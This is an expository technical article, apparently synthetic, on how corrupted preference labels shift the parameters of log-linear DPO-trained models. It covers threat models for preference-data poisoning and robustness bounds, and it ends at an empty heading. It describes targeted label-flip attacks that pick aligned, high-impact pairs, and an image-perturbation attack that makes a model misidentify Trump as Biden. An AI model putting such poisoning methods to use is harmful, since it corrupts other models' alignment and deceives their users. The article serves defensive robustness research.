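# How corrupted preference labels shift the parameters of a DPO-trained model, and what robustness bounds guarantee

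## Direct Preference Optimization and the log-linear model used to analyse it

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is preferred. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones and penalises drift from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers still use it. The 70-billion-parameter model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model family, went through a DPO stage, and *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred open models, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among other models trained with DPO.

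Some of the labels in such datasets are wrong. Annotators make mistakes and disagree with each other. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares labels that different pools of annotators gave to the same items, including 10,461 comparisons that both crowdworkers and screened experts judged, and finds large disagreement on individual items. For Apertus, a second language model scored the responses, so the data includes that model's errors. Someone with access to the dataset may also swap labels on purpose.

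Suppose a dataset holds 160,000 pairs and 1,600 of them are mislabelled. How different is the trained model from the one that correct labels would have produced, and can we bound the difference in advance without knowing which pairs are wrong? Answering these questions mathematically requires an exact loss function and a policy simple enough to analyse.

### From comparisons to a loss

DPO starts from a model of choice that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, each response y to a prompt x has an unknown reward r(x, y), and a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

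σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. The higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. At a gap of 1, then, 27% of honest labels mark the lower-reward response as preferred. Honest labels that contradict the rewards still count as clean data, so they are part of the baseline for parameter displacement, which is the distance between parameters trained on corrupted data and on clean data.

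The older procedure first fitted a reward model to the labels. It then searched for a policy π, meaning a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. As β goes to zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, and as β goes to infinity, it stays at the reference policy (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024, *Provably Robust DPO*).

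Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The derivation takes four steps.

1. The objective has an exact maximiser, π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The reason is that the objective equals −β times KL(π ‖ π_opt), plus a term that does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide.
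2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is a nuisance, because Z(x) sums over every possible response.
3. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels.
4. A trainable policy π_θ takes the place of π_opt, and training looks for the θ that makes the observed labels most probable.

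For pair i, with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the outcome is the DPO margin

z_i(θ) = β [ log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ]

and the loss ℓ_i(θ) = −log σ(z_i(θ)), averaged over all pairs. A positive margin means that training has raised the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by more than the rejected one. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has loss log 2, about 0.69. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

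### The log-linear policy

In a neural network the margin is a complicated function of billions of parameters. Most of the exact theory replaces the network with a log-linear policy,

π_θ(y | x) = exp(⟨θ, ψ(x, y)⟩) / Σ_{y'} exp(⟨θ, ψ(x, y')⟩),

where ψ(x, y) is a fixed vector of d numbers, the features of prompt and response, with length at most 1, and θ holds d trainable weights. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, use this definition, and later work on label flips adopts it from them. Chowdhury and colleagues explain how to obtain such features from a language model: remove the last layer, take what the remaining network computes as ψ, and let θ be the weights of the removed layer. Log-linear DPO therefore amounts to training one linear layer on frozen features. The correspondence is loose, since a real language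 model normalises its probabilities token by token and the formula above normalises over whole responses.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) trained a log-linear policy in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, using 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. A small sentence-embedding network turned each prompt and response into a vector of 384 numbers, which they scaled to length 1. DPO then adjusted only 384 weights. The resulting policy assigns probabilities to a given list of responses, 100 per prompt in their evaluation, and does not generate text.

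The gain from this simplification appears when one subtracts two log-probabilities. Each is a linear term minus the logarithm of the normalising sum, and that sum is the same for both responses because they share a prompt. What remains is

log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) = ⟨θ, v_i⟩, with v_i = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l).

The vector v_i is the feature difference of the pair. Since each feature vector has length at most 1, v_i has length at most 2. If the reference policy is log-linear too, with parameter θ_ref, the same subtraction applies to it and the margin becomes

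z_i(θ) = β ⟨θ − θ_ref, v_i⟩.

The margin is affine in θ, so it changes at a constant rate as θ moves along any straight line. This holds even if the reference policy is not log-linear, because the reference policy only adds a constant. Affinity can also be checked with derivatives. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the second derivative of a single log-probability is minus the covariance of the features under the current policy. This covariance is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities, and the margin's second derivative is zero.

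DPO has now turned into logistic regression, the standard method for fitting yes-or-no outcomes, with inputs βv_i, coefficients θ − θ_ref and no intercept. Two formulas carry most of the later theory. The gradient of one pair's loss is

∇ℓ_i(θ) = −β (1 − σ(z_i)) v_i,

and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

∇²ℓ_i(θ) = β² σ(z_i)(1 − σ(z_i)) v_i v_iᵀ.

Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so pair i always pushes θ in the direction of v_i. The factor 1 − σ(z_i) scales this push. It is one half at the start, falls towards 0 as the margin grows, and rises towards 1 as the margin becomes strongly negative. A mislabelled pair that conflicts with most of the data tends to end up with a negative margin, so it gets more weight than a well-fitted correct pair with the same ‖v_i‖. No pair's gradient can be longer than its impact score, s_i = β‖v_i‖, which is at most 2β. Flipping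 a pair's label changes its gradient by a vector of length s_i, and this change does not depend on θ.

### Convexity, smoothness and curvature

The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss. A function is convex if it never curves downwards in any direction, so any local minimum is also a global one. The log-linear DPO loss is convex because its Hessian is a sum of matrices v_i v_iᵀ with non-negative weights. A function is L-smooth if its curvature never exceeds L in magnitude, which means that the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Since σ(1 − σ) is at most 1/4 and ‖v_i‖² is at most 4, the DPO loss is β²-smooth.

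A function is m-strongly convex, for some m > 0, if it curves upwards by at least m in every direction. A light, steady push moves a marble at the bottom of a bowl only a little way up the wall. In a long valley with an almost flat floor, the same push along the floor moves the marble much further before the slope balances it. Corrupted labels act like the push, and m is the curvature in the flattest direction, so most bounds on how far the parameters move divide by m.

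For the log-linear policy m has an explicit formula. Yang and colleagues state it for a dataset from which some pairs have been removed; for the full dataset it reads

m = β² · c(R) · λ_min(Σ).

The matrix Σ is the average of v_i v_iᵀ over all pairs, and its smallest eigenvalue λ_min(Σ) measures how much the feature differences vary in the direction they cover least. The factor c(R) is the smallest value of σ(z_i)(1 − σ(z_i)) over all pairs and all θ within distance R of θ_ref.

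Both factors can be very small. The squared lengths of the v_i average at most 4 and are spread over d directions, so λ_min(Σ) is at most 4/d and m is at most β²/d. With 384 features and β = 1, m cannot exceed 0.0026 if training moves θ in all 384 directions. With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.000026. The other factor, σ(1 − σ), depends on the margins. It equals 0.25 at margin 0, about 0.1 at margin 2, 0.007 at margin 5 and 0.00005 at margin 10. It approaches zero as the margins grow without limit, so the loss flattens and no positive m holds over the whole parameter space.

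Theorists respond by assuming that the parameters stay within distance R of θ_ref during training, a region called the training ball. Yang and colleagues justify this by noting that training starts at the reference and runs for a finite time, but it remains an assumption, and a larger R means a smaller m. Nika and colleagues instead add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the loss. This adds λ to the curvature everywhere, but it also pulls the solution towards the reference policy.

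The phrase "every direction" excludes directions that the pairs cannot train. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, note that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no comparison can reveal such a shift. More generally, any direction at right angles to every v_i has zero curvature. The pairs never push θ in such a direction either, so the theorems define m over only the trained directions.

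### Why the simplification is popular

Han and colleagues give three reasons for starting with log-linear policies. The derivative of the margin, βv_i, does not depend on θ; the Hessian has no extra term; and the loss has positive curvature on a bounded parameter set, provided the comparisons cover every trained direction. None of these properties holds for a neural network. The margin is nonlinear in θ, which adds a second term to the Hessian that can be negative, and the loss is generally not convex. They can then bound the curvature only in a small ball around the true parameter, given enough data, and need a further argument to show that training ends inside that ball.

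*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which analyses DPO training spread over several machines, states that it uses log-linear policies to derive explicit expressions for constants that its convergence proof would otherwise have to assume. The proof does not otherwise need the policies to be log-linear. Robustness bounds benefit in the same way, because a bound with unknown constants cannot be evaluated numerically.

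The linear model can also be used to approximate a neural network. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a linear approximation of a network's margin around the initial parameters. The loss again becomes logistic regression, with one coefficient per network parameter, and the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities replaces v_i. If training starts at the reference policy, the constant term is again zero. The approximation is exact for a log-linear policy, but for a network it is reliable only near the initial parameters.

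### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of preference pairs |
| K | budget: the largest number of pairs an attacker may corrupt |
| K/N | attack fraction |
| θ_ref | parameter of the reference policy |
| β | DPO coefficient that scales the log-ratios to the reference policy |
| v_i | feature difference of pair i, preferred minus rejected |
| z_i | DPO margin of pair i |
| s_i | impact score, β‖v_i‖ |
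| R | radius of the training ball around θ_ref |
| m | curvature of the averaged loss in the trained directions |

In the Reddit experiment, N is 160,000 and K is 48,000, so the attack fraction is 0.3. Yang and colleagues describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are.

All formulas here use the loss averaged over N pairs. Some papers use the summed loss instead, including *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) and the work of Nika and colleagues. Their results convert to the averaged form when the loss, every gradient, every smoothness or curvature constant and the penalty coefficient λ are divided by N. With 160,000 pairs, λ = 1 in a summed loss corresponds to λ = 0.00000625 in an averaged one. The minimiser and any ratio of a gradient to a curvature stay the same, so displacement bounds of that form agree under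 both conventions. Yang, Xu and Lai also include β and the sign of the label in their feature vectors, so their v_i equals βv_i in the notation above.

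## How attacks on preference data are formalised

A bound on parameter displacement holds for a stated class of corruptions and for nothing outside it. Four questions define such a class: what the attacker may change, how much of it, what the attacker knows, and what outcome counts as success. The permitted kind and amount of change fix a set C(D) of datasets into which the attacker can turn the clean dataset D. A robustness certificate for displacement then has the form

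‖θ̂(D̃) − θ̂(D)‖ ≤ B for every D̃ in C(D),

where θ̂(·) is the parameter that training returns and B is a number. The attacker's knowledge and goal influence which member of C(D) the learner receives, but a worst-case bound covers all of them. If one class contains another, a certificate for the larger class also covers the smaller.

### Changing only the labels

The simplest model has no attacker. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every label flips with the same probability ε, which is below 1/2:

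Pr[(ỹ_w, ỹ_l) = (y_l, y_w)] = ε.

The tilde marks the observed data. At ε = 1/2, each label would be equally likely to be correct or flipped. The number of flips varies between draws. With 160,000 pairs and independent flips at ε = 0.3, it averages 48,000 with a standard deviation of about 183.

Real annotators err more on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the flip probability depend on the content of a pair and on how its two responses relate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates one such bias by drawing the flipped pairs with weights proportional to exp(2a_i), where a_i measures, in standard deviations, a feature of pair i unrelated to the true preference. A pair that scores one standard deviation higher gets about 7.4 times the weight. These errors are still random, but they can push training in a consistent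 direction, as an attacker would.

Chosen flips follow no probability law. Yang and colleagues, in their work on defences, let an attacker pick any set A of at most K pairs:

(ỹ_w, ỹ_l) = (y_l, y_w) for pairs in A, and (y_w, y_l) for all others, with |A| ≤ K.

A label-flipping attack changes at most K of the N preference labels and leaves the texts and the size of the dataset unchanged. For N = 160,000 and K = 48,000, there are more than 10^42,000 possible sets of flips, so nobody can check a certificate by trying them all. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) defines an adversary who inspects the dataset and then assigns any label to at most a fraction α of the pairs. Each assignment either keeps the original label or flips it, so this is the same class of attacks with K = αN.

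Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider a malicious annotator. They call this arguably the most realistic threat, since an annotator sets labels but cannot rewrite the texts. Their attacker works on probabilities. Let p_i be the probability that the label of pair i favours the first response, and let the vector p collect all N of them. The attacker replaces the honest vector p₀ with the solution of this problem:

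minimise ‖p − p₀‖, subject to 0 ≤ p_i ≤ 1 and the condition that every reward model minimising the expected loss under p has π† as its optimal policy.

π† is the policy the attacker wants. If the norm sums absolute differences, one certain flip and a shift of 0.1 on each of ten pairs both have norm 1. Actual labels are coarser, because the observed preference rate for a pair with m annotations can only be a multiple of 1/m. Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also idealise the victim by assuming it minimises the expected loss instead of the loss on a finite sample. Their victim trains a separate reward model, but RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policies in theory.

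### Adding or rewriting pairs

A person who can submit data has more options than one who only labels it. Nika and colleagues let the attacker add a set D′ of new pairs and look for the smallest set that works:

minimise |D′| subject to ‖π_L − π†‖₁ ≤ τ, where π_L is the policy trained on D ∪ D′.

The tolerance τ is the maximum distance from the target at which the attack still counts as a success. If D is empty, the attacker synthesises the entire dataset. This attacker knows the clean data, the reference policy and the training algorithm, and can produce two responses with any desired feature difference z. The last assumption is strong because no z can be longer than 2, and some shorter ones may not correspond to any fluent text. Nika and colleagues interpret it loosely in practice, so that the attacker, given a prompt and one response, finds a second response whose feature difference from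 the first is approximately z.

The added pairs need not contain a wrong label. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, study models that take images as well as text. Their attacker contributes P pairs of the form

(I_j + δ_j, x_j, y_w, y_l), where no pixel of δ_j exceeds b in absolute value.

The bound b keeps the change to image I_j imperceptible. The preferred response really is the better one, so a reviewer finds nothing to correct. In one task the attacker wants the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden while still recognising Biden. Formally, the attacker chooses the perturbations δ to

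minimise T(θ*(δ)), where θ*(δ) minimises the DPO loss on the original data plus the added pairs.

T is the log-probability score of the correct answer minus that of the attacker's answer, averaged over unaltered target images. A negative T means the model favours the attacker's answer. This attacker has the initial model's public weights but cannot modify the victim's existing data.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) lets the attacker rewrite existing data. Each tuple holds a label and two trajectories, which for a language model are two responses to a prompt. The attacker inspects all N tuples and can change up to εN of them arbitrarily, so D̃ and D differ in at most εN positions.

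Mandal and colleagues call their attack model Huber contamination, but that term usually means something weaker. In Huber's model, the data come from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ of an honest distribution P and an error distribution Q. This caps only the expected number of corrupted samples, at εN, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. Mandal and colleagues define an attacker who sees the sample first and then picks which points to alter, which *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) calls "strong contamination". A proof for Huber's mixture would not cover that attacker.

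### Moving the whole distribution

Distributionally robust methods limit a distance between probability distributions instead of counting altered pairs. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the distribution P₀ that generates prompts, responses and labels. Training then solves

min over θ of max over P of E_P[ℓ(θ)], where P ranges over all distributions with dist(P, P₀) ≤ ρ.

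Distributionally robust DPO minimises the worst-case expected loss over a ball of distributions, meaning all those within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The distance is either KL divergence or Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. The method is motivated by the concern that users may have different preferences from the annotators, which can happen without anyone tampering with the data. The worst-case loss caps the expected loss under every distribution in the ball, but it does not by itself determine how far the model's parameters θ move.

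Whether the ball contains label flips depends on the distance used to define it. Suppose every pair in a clean dataset has weight 1/N and no pair appears twice, even with its label reversed. Flipping K labels then moves the dataset by K/N in total variation distance, so a ball of that radius contains every attack with K flips. In Wasserstein distance of order 1, the shift is at most K/N times the distance between a pair and its flipped copy. A KL ball of any finite radius around the dataset excludes even one flip, because the flipped pair has zero weight in the clean data, which makes the divergence infinite. This problem does not arise if the ball is centred on a Bradley–Terry population, where both labels have positive probability.

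*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) places a total variation ball around the distribution of the ranking label alone, separately for each list of candidate responses. With two candidates and radius ρ, the ball covers random label flips at any rate up to ρ. If ρ is below 1, it does not cover flipping a deterministic label with probability 1.

### Which classes contain which

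| Threat model | What changes | Limit or cost | Attacker's knowledge | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Labels | Probability ε per pair | No attacker | Reward lost |
| Chosen flips (Yang and colleagues) | Labels | At most K of N pairs | Anything, including the defence | Gradient, parameter and policy shifts |
| Shifted label probabilities (Kusaka and colleagues) | Label probabilities | Norm of the shift | Labelled dataset | Target policy reached |
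| Added pairs (Nika and colleagues) | New pairs | Number added | Data, reference policy, learner | Policy within τ of target |
| Rewritten tuples (Mandal and colleagues) | Responses and labels | At most εN tuples | Full dataset | Reward lost |
| Distribution ball (Xu and colleagues) | Data distribution | Distance at most ρ | Not modelled | Worst expected loss |
| Perturbed images (Jian and Yang) | Images in added pairs | P pairs, pixel change at most b | Initial weights | Attacker's answer on target images |

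*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) gives a compact way to compare such classes of attack. It assigns a cost to changing one data point into another and lets the attacker make any changes whose average cost over the sample is at most 1. In a sample of N tuples, if every change to a tuple costs N/K, the attacker can change any K tuples arbitrarily. If flipping a label costs N/K and changing the text has infinite cost, the attacker can flip up to K labels but change nothing else. Every attack allowed under the second set of costs is also allowed under the first, so a certificate against K rewritten tuples also covers K label flips. A certificate against shifts in label probability that add up to K covers K flips too, because each flip is a shift of size 1.

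Random flipping could change every label, so no K below N is certain to cover it. However, the number of flips rarely goes far above its expected value. In the example with 160,000 pairs and ε = 0.3, the expected number is 48,000, and more than 48,600 flips occur in fewer than one draw in a thousand. A certificate against any 48,600 flips chosen by an attacker therefore covers nearly every random draw.

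A method that protects against random label flips does not necessarily protect against flips chosen by an attacker. Using the Reddit data, Yang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with the loss correction that Chowdhury and colleagues designed for random flips. They measured the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels to each resulting policy. When 30% of labels were flipped at random, the correction reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010. When an attacker chose the 30% to steer training towards a target, the correction raised it from 0.289 to 1.079. The correction removes the bias on average over independent flips, and a set chosen by an attacker need not resemble that average.

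Added pairs belong to neither of the fixed-size classes, because the dataset grows. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) notes that security researchers commonly call this additive model "data poisoning". Budgets for adding and altering records are not interchangeable. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), which certifies leaderboards that rank models by pairwise votes, counts an altered record as about two forged ones, because altering a vote removes an honest vote and adds a false one, while forging only adds a false one. The perturbed images of Jian and Yang are a restricted form of added pairs, and a certificate against label flips does not cover them for any K.

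### Goals and measures of success

A targeted attacker wants training to produce a particular policy, π†. Yang and colleagues look for the fewest label flips that bring the trained policy within τ of π†, optionally capping that number at K. If the attacker is untargeted, any degradation of the model will do, a goal known as availability. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) studies this goal for an attacker who changes fewer than half the labels in a training set to lower test accuracy.

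A single displacement bound can serve against both targeted and untargeted attacks. If no attack in the class moves the parameter further than B from its clean value, then none can bring training within r of a target parameter θ† that lies further than B + r from the clean value. The bound counts harmless movement as well as harmful movement, so it may be much larger than the damage an untargeted attacker could do.

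Parameter distance is the easiest measure to bound, but users experience the policy. The policy distance ‖π − π′‖₁ adds the absolute differences between response probabilities, averages over prompts, and runs from 0 to 2. For log-linear policies, Yang and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most half the squared parameter distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds the policy distance by the square root of twice the KL divergence. Together these give

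‖π − π′‖₁ ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖.

Yang and colleagues use a stricter conversion from Nika and colleagues, which requires a parameter distance of at most τ/(2√d). With d = 384 features and τ = 0.1, that limit is about 0.0026, whereas the conversion through KL divergence allows 0.1. Neither conversion holds in reverse, because the parameters can move far in a direction along which the features barely vary without changing the policy much.

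Chowdhury et al., Zhou et al. and Mandal et al. instead measure how far the trained policy's expected true reward falls below that of the best policy or another comparator. This gap usually exists even when the data is uncorrupted, because the dataset is finite. It therefore includes sampling error as well as the effect of corruption, and a bound on it does not bound displacement.

### When the attacker chooses, and with what knowledge

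An oblivious attacker decides how to corrupt the data distribution before seeing the sample, while an adaptive attacker sees the sample first. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that, for several contamination models, an adaptive attacker can simulate an oblivious one once the budget is rescaled. Blanc and Valiant prove a kind of converse: an algorithm that withstands the oblivious attacker on n points also withstands the adaptive one if it runs on n points drawn at random from a corrupted sample of order n⁴. For n = 1,000, that sample would contain about 10¹² preference pairs, ignoring constant factors, far more than any preference dataset mentioned here.

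The certificates of Yang and colleagues avoid this problem because they hold for every set of at most K flips, whether or not the attacker saw the data or studied the defence, provided the flips stay fixed once training starts. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* assumes a less informed attacker, who knows the training set but must commit before the defender trains the randomised models used to select data. *Certified Corruption Budgets* assumes better-informed attackers, who watch the published results and corrupt votes in bursts. A developer who collects preferences in repeated rounds could face similar attacks, and a certificate for one fixed dataset would cover only one round.

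Assuming the attacker knows everything makes a certificate conservative, because a bound that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against one who knows less. The same assumption makes a demonstrated attack less realistic, because an attack that needs the clean data, the features and the reference policy is a practical danger mainly where these are public or an insider has access to them.

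### What the defender must know

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows the flip rate, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Zhou and colleagues study a setting where the developer knows one flip rate exactly, because randomised response protects privacy by deliberately flipping each label with a chosen probability. An adversary may also corrupt further labels, and they prove that corruption after the privacy step is harder to handle than corruption before it.

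Elsewhere the flip rate is difficult to estimate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, although the experimenters had added no errors. Some of these labels may be wrong, but in other cases the reward model may be wrong, or an annotator may have made an honest choice between two nearly equal responses. Only the wrong labels count towards the flip rate, and the 22.9% figure does not separate them from the other cases.

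Certificates against chosen flips instead require an upper bound K on the number of flips. Records of who labelled what can supply this bound, because a contractor who labelled 2,000 pairs can have flipped at most 2,000. This reasoning fails if contractors collude or an intruder can edit the stored file. Tuning K for performance is unsafe. Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in datasets of 6,000 pairs and selected the K that kept their defences closest to the clean-trained policy on held-out pairs. Only 15 of the 36 selected values were large enough to cover the actual flips, even though the selection used a clean-trained policy that a real defender would not have.

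A trusted validation set would help with both problems, but neither Yang and colleagues nor *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* assume one. The latter paper considers web-scale and crowdsourced labels whose sources nobody can audit. A developer could pay experts to label a few thousand pairs, but crowdworkers and screened experts often disagreed in *Whose Gold?*, so the choice of experts would partly determine which labels count as clean.

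## What one flipped label does to the gradient

Suppose an annotator marks the wrong response in pair i and every other label is correct. For a log-linear policy, the effect on training has a very simple form. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on label-flip attacks, prove that the flip adds the vector βv_i to the gradient of that pair's loss, and that this vector is the same at every θ:

∇ℓ_i^flip(θ) − ∇ℓ_i(θ) = βv_i.

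The proof takes three lines. Swapping the two responses turns v_i into −v_i and the margin z_i into −z_i. Putting both changes into the gradient formula −β(1 − σ(z_i))v_i, and using 1 − σ(−z) = σ(z), gives

∇ℓ_i^flip(θ) = −β(1 − σ(−z_i))(−v_i) = βσ(z_i)v_i.

Subtracting the clean gradient leaves βσ(z_i)v_i + β(1 − σ(z_i))v_i = βv_i.

A correctly labeled pair moves the parameters along v_i with weight 1 − σ(z_i). Flipping the label reverses the direction and changes the weight to σ(z_i), so the two weights always sum to 1. At a margin of 3, the correct pair has a weight of only 0.05, while the flipped pair has a weight of 0.95. At a margin of −3, the weights are swapped, and most of the harm comes from losing a strong correct update.

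The same result follows from the loss. Since −log σ(−z) + log σ(z) = z, flipping pair i adds z_i(θ) = β⟨θ − θ_ref, v_i⟩ to its loss. This term is linear in θ, so the flip adds the constant vector βv_i to the gradient and leaves the Hessian unchanged.

### Many flips at once

If A is the set of flipped pairs, the gradient of the averaged loss changes by

(β/N) Σ_{i∈A} v_i.

Flipping one pair's label adds the same vector to the gradient whether or not other labels are flipped. A quadratic penalty around θ_ref doesn't change this vector, because the penalty contains no labels and its gradient cancels when the clean gradient is subtracted from the corrupted one.

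Flipping a label changes the loss by a linear function of θ, which has zero second derivative, so the Hessian stays the same. The Hessian's formula also shows this, because σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) has the same value at z and −z, and v_i v_iᵀ is the same for v_i and −v_i. A developer who has only corrupted data can therefore compute the clean loss's Hessian at any θ, and with it the curvature m for a given training ball. Yang and colleagues rely on this in their stability proofs for defended training. The flips may still lead training to a different θ, where the loss is flatter or steeper.

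There is an older and more general version of this result. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, split the loss of a linear classifier into a part without labels and a linear part that contains all of them. For log-linear DPO the split is

F(θ) = (1/N) Σ log(2 cosh(z_i/2)) − (β/2)⟨θ − θ_ref, v̄⟩,

where F is the averaged loss and v̄ is the average of all the v_i. The function cosh has the same value at z and −z, so the first term ignores the labels. Everything the labels contribute is in the single vector v̄. Two datasets with the same texts and the same v̄ therefore have the same loss function, however many of their labels differ.

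The number of wrong labels alone does not determine how much harm they do, because the effects of flipped labels can cancel, even with ordinary preferences. Suppose the labels for three responses to one prompt rank a above b, b above c, and c above a. The three feature differences sum to zero. Flipping all three labels reverses each difference, so the sum is still zero, and v̄ and the loss do not change.

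### Scores that survive corruption

Flipping a pair's label reverses v_i without changing its length, so the pair's impact score, β‖v_i‖, stays the same. Anyone with the features can therefore compute every pair's score from data that may already be corrupted, in one pass before training and without knowing the attack.

For the same reason, the score measures how much a flip would matter, not whether somebody flipped the pair. This is enough for a defence that limits the influence of high-scoring pairs, but not for one that tries to find the wrong labels.

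Some flips have no effect on the gradient. In the Reddit data, Yang and colleagues count 35,256 pairs with an impact score of zero, 22% of the 160,000 training pairs. Truncation is probably the cause. They feed the prompt and response to the embedding model together and cut the text off after 256 tokens, so a long prompt can leave no room for either response. The two feature vectors are then identical, so the pair contributes nothing to the gradient under either label.

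### The worst case for undefended DPO

Sort the scores from largest to smallest, s_(1) ≥ s_(2) ≥ … ≥ s_(N). For any set A of at most K flips,

‖(β/N) Σ_{i∈A} v_i‖ ≤ (1/N) Σ_{i∈A} s_i ≤ (1/N)(s_(1) + … + s_(K)) ≤ 2βK/N.

The first step uses the triangle inequality. The second holds because the K highest-scoring pairs have the largest total score of any K pairs. The third uses ‖v_i‖ ≤ 2. The bound holds at every θ and does not require a training ball or positive curvature.

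Flipping 1,600 of 160,000 preference labels at β = 0.1 moves the averaged gradient by at most 0.002. Flipping 48,000 at β = 1 moves it by at most 0.6. The whole clean gradient at the start of training is −(β/2)v̄, whose length is at most β. An attacker who can flip 30% of the labels may therefore be able to reverse the initial direction of training, and certainly can if the clean labels point in no consistent direction and the flipped pairs do.

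The limit 2βK/N is usually pessimistic. A feature difference has length 2 only if the two responses have opposite unit-length features, which is unlikely for two answers to the same prompt. If their features have cosine similarity 0.8, v_i has length 0.63, and the limit for such pairs drops to less than a third of 2βK/N. But the last step fails if the features are longer than 1. In one attack experiment, Yang and colleagues used embeddings from a different network, and the largest score in a subset of 50 Reddit pairs was 3.47 at β = 1. The bound that uses the actual scores still applies in that case.

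### When flips reinforce each other

The first step of the bound is an equality only if all the flipped v_i point in the same direction. In general,

‖Σ_{i∈A} v_i‖² = Σ_{i∈A} ‖v_i‖² + Σ_{i≠j} ⟨v_i, v_j⟩.

Suppose K flipped pairs all have feature differences of length a, and the cosine between two of them averages c. Their sum then has length a√(K + cK(K − 1)). For 1,600 flips, this gives:

| Average cosine c | Length of the sum |
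|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600a |
| 0.1 | 507a |
| 0.01 | 165a |
| 0 | 40a |
| −1/1,599 | 0 |

A slight common direction makes a large attack much stronger. An average cosine of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any two pairs, makes the total shift four times as long as it would be with no common direction.

The feature differences of flipped pairs can easily share a direction. If an attacker flips every comparison that one response lost, that response's features appear with the same sign in every flipped pair's difference. If the responses' features are orthogonal unit vectors, any two of these differences have cosine similarity 0.5. A trait that the features encode, such as length or politeness, can also create a shared direction across prompts if preferred responses tend to have more of it.

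Yang and colleagues measured alignment in two subsets of 401 Reddit pairs. The largest absolute cosine between two feature differences was 0.807 in a random subset and 0.263 in a subset chosen to avoid similar pairs. These maxima describe the most closely related pairs, not the average. They also ignore sign, so a cosine of −0.807 would count the same as 0.807, even though the effects of flipping both labels would then largely cancel.

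Random flips cancel only in part. If every label flips independently with probability ε, the averaged gradient shifts by εβv̄ on average, which weakens whatever direction the clean labels agree on. With ε = 0.3, the expected label vector shrinks from v̄ to 0.4v̄. Random deviations from this average shift largely cancel, leaving a typical deviation of at most 0.0023β in the averaged gradient for 160,000 pairs.

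An attack can do more damage by selecting flips for the direction of their gradient shifts as well as their length. Yang and colleagues compared two attacks that each flipped 48,000 pairs in the Reddit data. One flipped the highest-scoring pairs, and the other chose pairs to aim the summed shift at a target. Only 42% of the pairs flipped in the targeted attack were among the highest-scoring, but it moved the parameters of undefended DPO further from the clean-trained parameters, to a distance of 30.7 rather than 25.2. These distances also depend on curvature, so they do not measure the gradient shift alone.

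### Which other losses have this property

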